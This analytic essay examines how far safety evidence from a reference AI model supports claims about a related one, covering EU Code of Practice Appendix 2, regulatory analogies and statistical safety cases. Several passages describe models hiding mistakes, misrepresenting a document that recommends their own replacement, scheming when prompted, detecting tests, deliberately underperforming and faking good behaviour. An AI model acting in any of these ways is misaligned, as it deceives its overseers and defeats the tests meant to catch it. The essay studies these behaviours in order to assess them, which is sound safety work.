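The direct way to answer this question is to run the same tools on planted and unintended faults and compare the results. Every detection rate in this section so far comes from a planted fault. The research on emergent misalignment doesn't provide this comparison, because its faults were planted too. Even among those faults, a direction taken from one faulty model could make another worse.

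Mitrani Hadida and colleagues made one comparison that comes close. They used a test by Hopman and colleagues in which a model has to summarise a spreadsheet that recommends replacing the model itself. Before its last stage of training, their organism misrepresented the recommendation 13% of the time, while the original Kimi never did. This was a higher rate than any commercial model in the test showed under the same instructions. When the instructions encouraged the model to act on its own initiative, Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from 3% to about 90%, while the organism's changed by a few points at most. The organism usually gave disruption to the executives it worked for as the reason for its omissions, and rarely its own survival. So two models could give the same misleading summary but respond very differently to a change in instructions. A safeguard that controlled those instructions would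 look useless when tested on the organism and excellent when tested on Gemini.

That comparison concerns behaviour, not detection, and Gemini's high rate came from a prompt written to provoke scheming. Hopman and colleagues found that commercial models rarely schemed without such prompting, so researchers have few natural cases of this most serious fault to compare with their model organisms.

Researchers could make the comparison now for more common faults such as flattery, which arises in ordinary training and which testers can measure from behaviour alone. AuditBench already contains models with planted flattery. Researchers could give the same auditor these models and others that learned to flatter in ordinary training, match the two groups for how much they flatter, and see whether the auditor finds the fault equally often in both. The auditor should also examine models with no known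 fault, so that false alarms count against it.

Developers have the best models for testing whether tools that find planted faults also find faults acquired in ordinary training. OpenAI, for example, has both GPT-6.1 Astra and its less deceptive predecessor. It could give both to auditors without telling them which is which, have them use tools that had done well on model organisms, and record whether they found the difference. One such trial would provide little evidence, but a series covering every release that a developer delayed or withdrew because of its behaviour would give a rough estimate of how often success on planted faults carries over to real ones. The estimate would cover only faults that the developer had already caught by other means, which are probably the easier ones to find.

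## When do regulators accept evidence from a reference product?

The EU already lets developers rely on safety results from one model when assessing another, although developers have not yet built a record showing how often such results carry over. Appendix 2 of the *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's Code of Practice reduces a developer's duties for a new model that resembles one whose risks the developer has already judged acceptable. The Future of Life Institute reproduces the chapter in full. The chapter covers only the most advanced general-purpose models, and its drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it.

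### What Appendix 2 requires

The developer makes the comparison separately for each "systemic risk", so a model can qualify for one risk and not for another. The developer must cover four of these risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

A "safe reference model" has to meet three conditions:

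- assessment: its developer has completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and given the EU's AI Office a report, or else the model was on the market before the chapter's publication;
- visibility: the developer relying on it knows enough about its architecture, abilities, tendencies and safeguards;
- no contrary evidence: there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

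Developers automatically meet the visibility condition for their own models. For a competitor's model, they can assume it is met only if they have everything they would need to do the full assessment themselves, including the model's parameters. In practice, this mostly limits developers to their own models and models that anyone can download.

The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more:

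- scenarios: the developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm;
- benchmarks: the new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on light-weight tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk;
- known differences: the developer knows of no difference in abilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

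A propensity is something a model tends to do, as opposed to something it can do. As an exception to the benchmark condition, a developer may disregard minor increases in ability that don't materially increase the risk.

A developer that meets all these conditions doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators before release, give them free access to the model afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk identified, the developer can also skip the report updates otherwise required at least every six months for its most capable models. It still has to explain to the AI Office how the two models meet the criteria.

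The Safety and Security chapter is less clear about how much internal testing the developer can skip. It doesn't list internal evaluations among the exemptions, but it refers to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos, founder of the risk management organisation SaferAI, expected developers to have "very few specific things to do" for the smaller models in a family. If he is right, the exemption covers much more than external evaluation.

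### Heron, Plover and Wren

Suppose Heron's developer has put it through the full assessment, with outside evaluators, and now wants to release a medium-sized model called Plover and the much smaller Wren. Some invented results show what each condition would pick up:

| Test | Heron | Plover | Wren | Condition it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, correct answers | 84% | 76% | 61% | Benchmarks |
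| Planning a chemical synthesis, tasks solved | 52% | 41% | 18% | Benchmarks |
| Breaking into a simulated network, tasks solved | 38% | 29% | 6% | Benchmarks |
| Disguised harmful requests, share answered | 3% | 4% | 9% | Known differences, if anyone runs it |
| Mistakes hidden from the user | 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.5% | Known differences, if anyone runs it |

Plover and Wren both pass the benchmark condition easily. For chemical weapons, this is a good argument for safety, because a model that is worse at chemistry than Heron probably can't give a poisoner better help, provided the testers got each model to do its best. But Wren answers three times as many disguised requests as Heron, so its safeguards are weaker. We can't tell from the benchmark scores alone whether Wren's answers are useful enough to cancel the benefit of its being worse at chemistry.

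The argument is much weaker for loss of control. The chapter lists propensities that can cause systemic risk, including misalignment with human intent, lawlessness, seeking power and colluding with other AI systems, but the benchmark condition doesn't require a test for any of them. They count only if the developer knows that the two models differ on them. A developer who has never measured how often Plover hides mistakes doesn't know that it does so five times as often as Heron, so the rule gives developers a reason not to measure these propensities.

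The Code has other protections. Developers must evaluate propensities as well as capabilities, include open-ended testing, and monitor their models after release. A developer who ignored obvious warning signs would also struggle to claim that it had no reasonable grounds for concern. But the propensity evaluations and open-ended tests are internal, so they help only if the developer hasn't reduced them because Plover resembles Heron.

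Another defence is that low ability limits the damage a badly behaved model can do. This is reasonable for escape or sabotage, since Wren can't break into many networks whatever its tendencies, but hiding a mistake takes very little skill. Small models are also cheap, so Wren may have many more users than Heron. The chapter recognises the number of users as a source of risk, but the condition on known differences doesn't name it. The developer would have to consider it when looking for new scenarios, or as one of the "other reasonable grounds".

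The benchmark condition can flag a badly behaved model by accident. GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and also better at complex tasks. A developer comparing the two under Appendix 2 would probably have found that the newer model scored too high and needed a full assessment. But if its deception had increased without any gain in ability, the benchmark scores would not have flagged the model.

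### How wide should the safety margin be?

Developers must allow for measurement error and missing information with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". The chapter gives no number for this margin, but the statistics of benchmarks suggest a minimum.

Suppose Heron and a new model both score 80% on a benchmark of 500 independent questions. The standard error of the difference between their scores is

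√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points. The new model could then easily be four points better than Heron and have scored the same through bad luck. To be 95% confident that it is no better, the developer would need it to score about four points lower. If the developer wants only to rule out an increase of two points or more, and the models are in fact equally good, it needs about 5,000 questions per model for an 80% chance of succeeding. GPQA has 448. (Giving both models the same questions helps, because some questions are hard for everyone and the scores then tend to move together.)

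Two similar scores on a small benchmark don't show that the models are equally capable. This kind of margin also covers only chance error. If the new model detects that it is being tested and deliberately does worse, it can score far below Heron, and the margin doesn't account for that.

### When the reference model loses its status

If Heron causes a serious incident and no longer counts as safe, the developer has six months to find another reference model for Plover and Wren or to complete everything it skipped.

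The developer can't just wait in the meantime, because an incident involving a similar model is one of the listed reasons for updating a model's report, and the developer may keep Plover on sale only if its risks are still acceptable. But the developer could replace Plover before the six-month deadline and never find out whether it had been safe. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the documentation for one of the company's smaller models, came out in August, and the documentation for that model's successor followed in September.

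### Hip implants, solvents and a rocket

Regulators in other industries have accepted evidence from reference products for decades, and their experience shows what can go wrong.

In the United States, most medical devices that need review before sale go through the 510(k) process, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the manufacturer must have data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Most applications contain no clinical trial. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court noted that the process is focused on equivalence, not safety.

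Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) looked at 113 recalls of devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judged could cause serious harm or death. Of these devices, 80 had come through 510(k) and only 21 through the stricter approval process, which requires direct evidence of safety. Devices with serious faults can therefore pass 510(k) review, but these counts don't prove that 510(k) devices are more dangerous, because far more devices take that route.

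REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, lets companies predict a substance's toxicity from tests on similar substances instead of running new tests, a method called read-across. Substances can count as similar if they share a chemical group, share breakdown products, or have a property that changes in a regular way across a series. Companies often use read-across because it saves money and animals. The European Chemicals Agency has often rejected their arguments because they showed that two molecules have similar structures without explaining why the molecules should be equally toxic.

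The solvent hexane shows why the agency insists on an explanation. The body turns hexane into a compound that attacks the nerves, and workers who breathed it in shoe factories lost feeling in their hands and feet. Hexane's molecule is a chain of six carbon atoms. Pentane, with five, and heptane, with seven, are not known for damaging nerves, so interpolating between them would wrongly predict that hexane is harmless. Plover is a similar case, since it hides mistakes more often than either the larger model or the smaller one.

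IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as the controllers that shut down a chemical plant, lets engineers claim that a component is "proven in use". They need documented experience with that specific configuration, in conditions the same as or very close to those of the new use, and a reliable way of noticing failures. An annex on software gives how much failure-free operation is needed for 95% confidence, which follows from the 3/n bound. For systems that run continuously, the requirement ranges from 300,000 hours at the lowest of four safety levels to 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years, at the highest.

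The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 shows why the conditions of use matter, although the rocket wasn't certified under this standard. Engineers had reused navigation software that had worked well on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 picked up sideways speed much faster, which produced a number too large for the space the program had reserved for it. The rocket was lost about 40 seconds into the flight.

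| Practice | What makes two products similar | Nearest equivalent for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| US device clearance | Intended use and technology | A product with a narrow use, such as a tutoring app; general-purpose models have no single use |
| Chemical read-across | Structure, breakdown products or a regular pattern | A measured trend in the same behaviour across several models |
| "Proven in use" | The same configuration in the same conditions | An unchanged model with the same instructions, tools and kind of users |
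| Appendix 2 | Scenarios, benchmark scores and no known material differences | Already written for AI models |

Device makers and chemists can examine a product's structure and often know how it causes harm. AI models with the same architecture and training procedure don't necessarily behave alike, as with the copies of BERT. The standard for service history applies best to AI models, because a developer can check that every parameter is unchanged and can log how people use the model. But that history, like any test record, no longer counts as evidence once the model is updated.

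Read-across offers a useful idea for families of models. Appendix 2 allows a developer to assess only the largest model and reason downwards. If the developer also fully assessed Heron and Wren, it would at least have evidence from both sides of Plover. The hexane case suggests that it should still run a few propensity tests on Plover itself, which would take far less work than another full assessment.

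### Ten steps of two per cent

Reference products become riskier when each new product relies on the one before it. If a regulator accepts an increase in risk of up to 2% each time, ten steps allow

1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22,

an increase of 22%. After 35 steps, the risk has doubled, and nobody has approved an increase of more than 2%.

The ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant made by DePuy, came from such a chain. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip*, traced its predicates back through about 95 devices and five decades. The process never required a clinical trial of the implant. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after figures from England and Wales showed that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years.

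Appendix 2 seems to rule out such chains. A reference model has to have completed the full assessment, and when a developer loses its reference model, it must complete the "exempted and/or reduced" parts of the assessment for the models that relied on it. This implies that a similarly safe model hasn't completed the full assessment, so it can't serve as a reference itself. If Plover relies on Heron, the developer has to compare every later model with Heron rather than Plover, so ten successive increases of 2% can't compound into a 22% increase over Heron.

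However, the chapter never states this outright. A developer could argue that Plover completed the full process, since the process allows some models to go without external evaluators. The AI Office could remove the ambiguity by adding one sentence when it reviews the Code, which it must do at least every two years, according to the European Commission's questions and answers.

A developer can also assess a new model fully and use it as the reference for the next comparison. Each new reference model may still be more capable than the last, but in a full assessment the developer judges whether the model's risks are acceptable in themselves, not whether they are close to its predecessor's. The quality of that judgement matters a great deal because every later comparison depends on it.

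### Models from before July 2025

The exception for older models is a larger gap, because a model that was on the market before the chapter's publication can serve as a reference even if it never had a full assessment. The drafters named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the advanced models of the time. All three developers had tested their models, but not under the Code's rules.

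American device law began the same way. Devices on the market before 28 May 1976 could serve as predicates although the FDA had never reviewed them, and some chains of clearances lead back to them. A regulator that has not yet reviewed any products has little alternative, since it would otherwise have to assess every existing product before approving a new one.

The benchmark condition makes the exception less dangerous for AI than it was for hip implants, because a model that relies on o3 can be only slightly more capable than o3. As the best models improve, this route will become useless to developers at the frontier, though it will remain useful for cheap models with many users. The Commission requires models marketed before 2 August 2025 to comply with the AI Act by 2 August 2027, so their developers will have to address the models' risks by then. However, Appendix 2 sets no date after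 which an unassessed model stops qualifying as a reference.

Propensities have no comparable ceiling. If nobody measured how often an old model deceived its users, regulators can't know whether a new one does so more often, and the condition on known differences can't be applied. For these references especially, the AI Office would have good reason to ask for new tests of both models.

The Code is stricter than American law when a reference turns out to be unsafe. Under Appendix 2, Plover's developer would have six months to respond. In the US, a device doesn't automatically lose its clearance when its predicate is recalled. Manufacturers can often keep using the recalled device as a predicate, unless the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found that it violates certain rules.

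### How developers have reused assessments

It is hard for outsiders to tell how often developers have used Appendix 2. Developers send their justifications to the AI Office, and the provision that exempts a similarly safe model from external testing also exempts its developer from publishing a summary.

The AI Office has also had little time to show its interpretation through penalties, because enforcement began only in August 2026. The Commission promised to treat signatories who fell short before then as acting in good faith. Others already interpret the provision differently. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes the exemption as applying to a model "already proven comparably safe". Appendix 2 requires less than proof, since a model qualifies partly because its developer knows of no relevant difference.

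Google signed the Code, and its model cards (the documents that describe each model at release) show how one developer reuses assessments. Their reasoning is based on Google's own Frontier Safety Framework, not on Appendix 2. The framework sets "critical capability levels", above which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* argues that the model is unlikely to reach any of these levels because it is less capable than Gemini 3 Pro, which didn't reach them. The *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* card likewise cites an evaluation of the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

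This is the same argument as the one from Heron to Wren, and it is sound for questions of ability. It supports much less about behaviour, because Gemini 3 Flash's lower ability doesn't show that it is as well behaved as Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) names four main areas of risk and describes the approach to misalignment as exploratory.

Google used a reference model in another way in September 2026, when its model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (Google DeepMind, 2026) relied on the assessment of the model's immediate predecessor, Gemini 3.7 Flash. Google justifies this by saying it found no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" in the areas its framework covers, although the card advertises better performance in software engineering and in office work done by agents. Under Appendix 2, a developer making this argument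 would probably have to rely on the exception for minor increases.

This comparison is more reassuring if the older model was far below the limits. Google DeepMind had found that Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the "alert threshold", an early warning set below the critical level, for both cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. In the weapons tests, some experts got accurate and usable information from the model for every stage of both scenarios. Google judged the model to be below the critical level because average scores were modest and experts had to steer it towards certain details. When a reference model is this close to a limit, even a small increase in capability matters, so the comparison needs a wide margin. The new card doesn't give the margin or the scores behind the comparison.

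The assessment also found that Gemini 3.7 Flash could correctly identify when it was in a test environment, though it couldn't bypass the restrictions there. The finding about its abilities may still hold for the next model. But a finding about its honesty would be weaker evidence about the next model, because Gemini 3.7 Flash may have detected that it was being tested.

Google did run some behavioural tests on the new model. It scored 5.4 percentage points worse than Gemini 3.7 Flash on an automated test of whether answers in several languages follow Google's safety policies. Google DeepMind calls this a slight regression and says staff who reviewed the flagged answers found that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. That may well be true, but as with GPT-6.1 Astra, the developer found the change by testing the new model directly.

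These cards also make it hard to see slow drift. The card for each of the two models compares its content safety with the previous version's. Excessive refusals, for example, rose by 0.84 points from 3.6 to 3.7 and by 1.1 points from 3.7 to 3.8. A reader can't add the two figures, because Google improved its tests along the way and warns that results aren't directly comparable with those on earlier cards. Google could make drift easier to see by running its current tests on the same older model every time. For its approach to evaluating content safety, the 3.8 card refers readers to the 3.7 card, which refers them to the 3.6 card, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* refers them to the one for 3.5.

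Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that took effect in October 2024, guarded against this kind of drift by comparing each new model with the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment. A new assessment was due once a model had four times as much "effective compute", which combines computing power with gains in training efficiency, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Suppose that each new model has twice the effective compute of the one before. A developer that compares each model only with its immediate predecessor never reaches the factor of four, whereas one that compares it with the last fully assessed model reaches that factor at the second step. However, compute is a poor measure of whether a model has become less honest.

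Similarity to a reference model can also be a reason to presume that a new model is dangerous. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for companies that want to follow the Code, published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Its tier for chemical and biological weapons refers to three models whose developers had taken extra precautions because the models might already be dangerous: Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. A new model that does about as well on biology benchmarks is presumed to belong in the same tier, unless better evidence, such as a study in a real laboratory, indicates otherwise. Matching scores are a better basis for this presumption than for an exemption, because if the resemblance is superficial, the developer has added safeguards it didn't need and can run the laboratory study to justify removing them.

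## How can direct and reference evidence be combined in one safety argument?

Under Appendix 2, a new model either counts as similar to its reference model or it doesn't, but most evidence from other models deserves partial weight. Littlewood and Wright observe that assessors of safety-critical systems often combine tests, experience with similar systems and expert judgement rather informally. More formal methods let a reviewer see how much of a claim depends on each.

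Suppose Heron's developer wants to put a successor, Heron 2, into the tutoring app. Testers have held 3,000 conversations with Heron 2 and 27,000 with nine earlier models, and none of the models gave instructions for making a nerve agent. How many of the 27,000 should count towards a claim about Heron 2?

### Counting a reference test as a fraction of a test

Medical statisticians face the same question when an old drug trial resembles a new one. Many of them use a "power prior", which *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2023) credits to Ibrahim and Chen. If the earlier models fail with probability p, they pass all 27,000 tests with probability (1 − p)²⁷⁰⁰⁰. The analyst raises this expression to a power α between 0 and 1, which has the same effect as multiplying the number of tests by α. The 3/n bound for Heron 2 becomes

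p ≈ 3 / (3,000 + 27,000 × α).

| Weight α | Tests that count | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 16,500 | 1.8 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 5,700 | 5.3 in 10,000 |
| 0 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The limit changes by a factor of ten depending on the weight, which somebody has to choose. Heron 2's clean record hardly helps with that choice, because a safe Heron 2 would pass its tests whether or not it resembled the earlier models. If an analyst starts by treating all weights from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, and all failure rates too, the average weight is 0.5. After 3,000 clean tests on Heron 2 it rises to 0.56, and even an unlimited number of clean tests would raise it only to 0.67. Failures are more informative, and three in the 3,000 tests would lower the average weight to about 0.17.

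Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022) proved in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* that this happens quite generally. In their example, two trials compared the same pair of drugs for a bowel infection and got almost identical results, with risk ratios of 1.17 and 1.16, but the agreement barely changed the distribution of the weight. They explain that two trials provide only one comparison between trials, however many patients each has. For the same reason, 50,000 conversations with five models provide little evidence about a sixth model.

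Pawel and colleagues suggest fixing the weight from outside knowledge of how similar the datasets are. They also mention using the weight that makes the observed results most probable, but that would be unsafe here. If neither the direct nor the reference tests had any failures, that weight is always 1, even if Heron 2 has passed only one test.

Another weakness of the power prior for safety claims is that clean reference results can only lower the limit, whatever weight they are given. The method therefore cannot account for a suspicion that Heron 2 is worse than its predecessors, as GPT-6.1 Astra was.

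### What one per cent of doubt costs

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from the doubt instead. Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that a system's failure rate is below y, and won't commit to anything more. In the worst case that fits this belief, the rate is exactly y if the expert is right, and the system fails every time if the expert is wrong. The chance that it fails on the next demand is then

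(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

With x = 0.01 and y = 0.0001, the total is 0.0101, or about 1 in 99. The doubt contributes a hundred times as much to it as the failure rate does. More work on the failure rate would be wasted, because lowering y to one in a million would still leave the total just above 1%.

Bishop and colleagues had seen people reason more loosely when Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the early 1990s. Experts couldn't agree that the software in its main protection system would fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the simpler backup system could support a stronger claim. Some people involved seemed to argue that, since they were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, they could treat 1 in 1,000 as certain. The formula justifies this only if they were 99.91% confident of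 the stronger figure. Testers later ran the final software through 5,000 simulated demands, which supported the 1 in 1,000 figure at 99% confidence.

### How tests soften the worst case

The bound is so harsh because it allows for a system that always fails. A few clean tests rule that out. Bishop and colleagues worked out the new worst case, in which a bad system fails just rarely enough to have a decent chance of passing. For Heron 2, suppose the developer was confident before testing it that its failure rate was below 1 in 10,000. We can compare 1% doubt with 9%, which is what Littlewood and Strigini's rule for development methods gives after nine successes out of nine:

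| Clean tests on Heron 2 | Worst case with 1% doubt | Worst case with 9% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 in 10,000 | 901 in 10,000 |
| 50 | 1.7 in 10,000 | 8.0 in 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1.01 in 10,000 | 1.12 in 10,000 |

(These figures are the chance of failure in the next conversation, so they aren't directly comparable with the 95% limits above. The 3,000 tests also mustn't be among the developer's reasons for its initial confidence, or they would count twice.)

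Evidence from the earlier models supports a lower failure rate than 3,000 tests could establish alone, and the direct tests limit how far that estimate could be wrong if Heron 2 does not resemble those models. But the calculation assumes that tests represent real use and that somebody recognises every failure, so it removes only doubts that a test could settle. If the 1% is Ben's doubt, that Heron 2 behaves well only while people are testing it, the clean tests do not reduce it and the worst case stays at about 1 in 99. Much of the important doubt about language models is of this kind.

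No number of good tests can bring the worst case below y. To get lower, the expert has to believe that the system may have no faults at all. Clean tests then gradually turn this possibility into near certainty. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, think such a belief can be reasonable for very simple programs or narrow kinds of failure, but that experience with earlier products usually can't support it, because those products are too few and not similar enough. The belief would be hard to defend for claims about what a language model might write, though it's more plausible for a claim that Heron 2 can't send emails because the app doesn't connect it to a mail server.

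### "No worse than the old system"

A developer may find it easier to defend the claim that a new system is at least as reliable as its predecessor than to defend a specific failure rate. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, examine what follows if an assessor has a given level of confidence that the new system fails no more often than the old one. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case chance that the new system fails on a given demand is 11%. After 1,000 tests without a failure, it is 0.104%, and no number of further tests can bring it below 0.1%.

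Modest confidence may not reduce the amount of testing needed. In another example, with c at 90%, the assessor needs 100,000 failure-free tests to reach a worst case of 1.14 in 10,000. The ordinary calculation, which ignores the old system, needs about 40,000 to put a 99% upper limit at the same figure. The comparison is rough because the two measures differ, but it suggests that c has to be close to 1 before the old system's record helps a cautious assessor much.

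Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old system's range of plausible failure rates as the starting point for the new one, even when the assessor is *certain* that the new system is no worse. This shortcut can understate the risk, although it seems cautious. In one of their examples, it gives an expected failure rate of 0.9 in 100,000 after 100,000 clean tests, while the true worst case is 2.6 in 100,000. The shortcut assumes that if the old system was bad, the new one might be equally bad, in which case the tests would probably expose it. But the new one might be just enough better to pass the tests.

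*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) applies similar reasoning to self-driving cars that change after a period of safe driving. Retrained language models raise the same problem, but further training can change them in ways nobody intended, so high confidence that a retrained model is no worse than the earlier version needs its own evidence.

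### A specimen safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lays out a safety case for frontier AI as a diagram that leads from an overall goal down to the evidence for each part. A short case for Heron 2 fits in a table. Its claim is that, in the tutoring app with the current system prompt and filters, at most 5.3 in 10,000 conversations end with instructions for making a nerve agent, at 95% confidence. This limit gives the earlier models a weight of one tenth.

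| Evidence | Assumption | Test that could refute it | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 clean conversations with Heron 2 | They resemble conversations in the app | Compare them with a random sample from a small first release | Add the missing kinds of request and test again |
| A judge model found no failures | The judge catches nearly all failures | Hide 200 known failures among the transcripts | Divide the limit by the share that the judge caught |
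| Heron 2 behaved well in every test | It behaves the same when nobody is testing it | Remove signs of testing from the prompts and see whether its behaviour changes | The tests may set no limit at all |
| 27,000 clean conversations with nine earlier models | Ten of them are worth one with Heron 2 | Forecast Heron 2's results from those models, then check | Use a lower weight; at zero, the limit is 1 in 1,000 |
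| An audit that finds planted goals found none in Heron 2 | Planted goals resemble those from ordinary training | Run the audit on a model that the developer withdrew for misbehaving | Drop the audit from the case |
| Both sets of conversations | No blind spot affects both | Have outsiders write new tests and score them with a different judge | Repeat both sets with the new tests |

The last column matters as much as the others because some assumptions are more important than others. If the forecasts go badly, the developer can fall back on the weaker claim of 1 in 1,000, but no such fallback exists if Heron 2 behaves well only in tests. Writing this column before running the tests also makes it harder for the developer to explain away a bad result.

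None of these tests can prove an assumption. If the judge catches all 200 hidden failures, it could still miss up to 1.5% of failures like those under the 3/n bound, and it may miss more of another kind. The audit doesn't contribute to the 5.3 in 10,000 figure. It gives the developer some reason to believe that Heron 2 isn't faking good behavior, but nobody knows how strong that reason is.

The safety case also needs records that distinguish between types of failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should abandon its planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They found that when the records don't distinguish these failures, even an assessor who tries to be cautious may reach dangerously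 optimistic conclusions. The tutoring app's filter can fail in the same two ways, by blocking chemistry homework or by letting instructions for a weapon through, so its records need to count the two types of error separately.

A developer can extend such a case after release. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes an operator monitoring a system in use and relaxing the restrictions on it as confidence grows. Heron 2 could start with one school, and each month without a safety incident would add direct evidence from real conversations. This approach works only for harms that would be tolerable if they happened once.

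### Anthropic's risk reports

Some published risk assessments combine direct and reference evidence, though less formally. In October, Anthropic (2025) completed a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would cause a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. Anthropic's general reasons for thinking the risk was low were that Opus 4 itself was unreliable at long and complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. No decision under Anthropic's safety policy depended on the report.

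In the February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". It based this rating partly on audits of the model and internal monitoring, and partly on evidence from earlier models. Anthropic argued that people had used those earlier models so widely that they would probably have seen warning signs if any of the models had consistently pursued misaligned goals. It considered Opus 4.6 similar enough to Opus 4.5 in training and capabilities for this record to be relevant.

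This is a reasonable argument, and the record behind it is far larger than any test suite. Like the case for Heron 2, it combines a record of earlier models with a claim that the new model is similar to them. Its weakest part is the assumption that people would have noticed misalignment. A model that pursued a hidden goal competently would leave few signs, so years of use without incident are better evidence against clumsy misalignment than against careful misalignment. The argument also weakens as models get better at hiding their goals, because this ability makes the new model less similar to the old one.

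METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of the report and judged that it generally represented the evidence clearly. METR also used some reference evidence of its own. Separately from the review, it had measured the length of software tasks that Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6 could complete, and the results informed its impressions of what recent Anthropic models could do and how prone they were to cheating.

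Anthropic doesn't always use tests of one model to support safety claims about related models. Another of its risk reports includes separate alignment assessments for a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals and for Claude Gov, a variant based on Sonnet 4.5. This is sensible for the first variant because many safety tests measure refusals.

### When both kinds of evidence have the same blind spot

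Direct and reference evidence can have the same gap if they come from the same tests. NDTV quotes the Opus 4.6 report as saying that "newly-developed evaluations" showed both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to be more susceptible to harmful misuse when they operated a computer through its graphical interface. If older tests had missed this weakness in Opus 4.5, they would probably have missed it in Opus 4.6 too. A reviewer with clean results from both models would then have learned nothing about it.

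Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that Heron 2 is unsafe. If it is unsafe, the direct tests and the reference evidence each have a 20% chance of missing the problem. If it is safe, both always come out clean. How likely should the reviewer think it is that Heron 2 is unsafe after two clean results?

| How the two kinds of evidence are related | Chance that both miss an unsafe model | Chance that Heron 2 is unsafe |
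|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4% | 0.4% |
| Half of each one's misses come from a shared blind spot | 11% | 1.2% |
| Both always miss the same problems | 20% | 2.2% |

In the last case, the reviewer might as well have looked at only one of them. The two can easily share blind spots, because the same judge may score both sets of conversations, the same people may have written both sets of prompts, or both models may recognise the test because its questions were in their training data.

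Discounting the reference evidence doesn't solve this problem, because the weight α corrects only for differences between the models. If the judge misses every dangerous answer written in Welsh, it misses them in the 3,000 tests on Heron 2 as well as in the other 27,000. Setting α to zero would still give a limit of 1 in 1,000, and that limit would be wrong.

Similarity between the models makes the reference evidence more useful, because tests on Heron can reveal a weakness that Heron 2 has inherited. This differs from using separately written programs as backups for each other, where shared faults are a problem. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, trace those faults to causes such as a flaw in a common specification. Faults shared by the tests also weaken the safety argument, so the developer should want models that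 are as alike as possible and tests that are as different as possible. Running one fixed test suite on a whole family of similar models meets only the first of these conditions.

### Forecasting the next model's results

A developer could justify a particular weight by showing that the behaviour of its earlier models predicts that of its later ones. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, an article for the research organisation GovAI, proposes "prediction evaluations" to measure how well people understand their models. In his example, a developer gives a regulator a model and its test results. The regulator writes new tests of the same general kind and describes them to the developer, but doesn't let it run them. The developer predicts whether the model will succeed at each one, and the regulator then runs them and counts the correct predictions. A developer that does little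 better than chance doesn't understand how the model's behaviour generalises, and the regulator could demand more tests or block the release.

Chan also suggests comparing the developer's forecasts with those of people who know only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it, to see whether the developer's detailed test results add anything. If the regulator penalises only forecasts that make a model look too safe, developers will learn to predict the worst every time, so he suggests grading their reasoning as well or penalising consistent pessimism.

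Chan's proposal concerns new tests of the same model, but the same procedure could score the forecasts simple induction needs from one model to the next. Before testing Heron 2, the developer would give each forecast a range and deposit the list with someone outside the company. If the 95% ranges contain the result only 60% of the time, the developer has been giving the earlier models too much weight.

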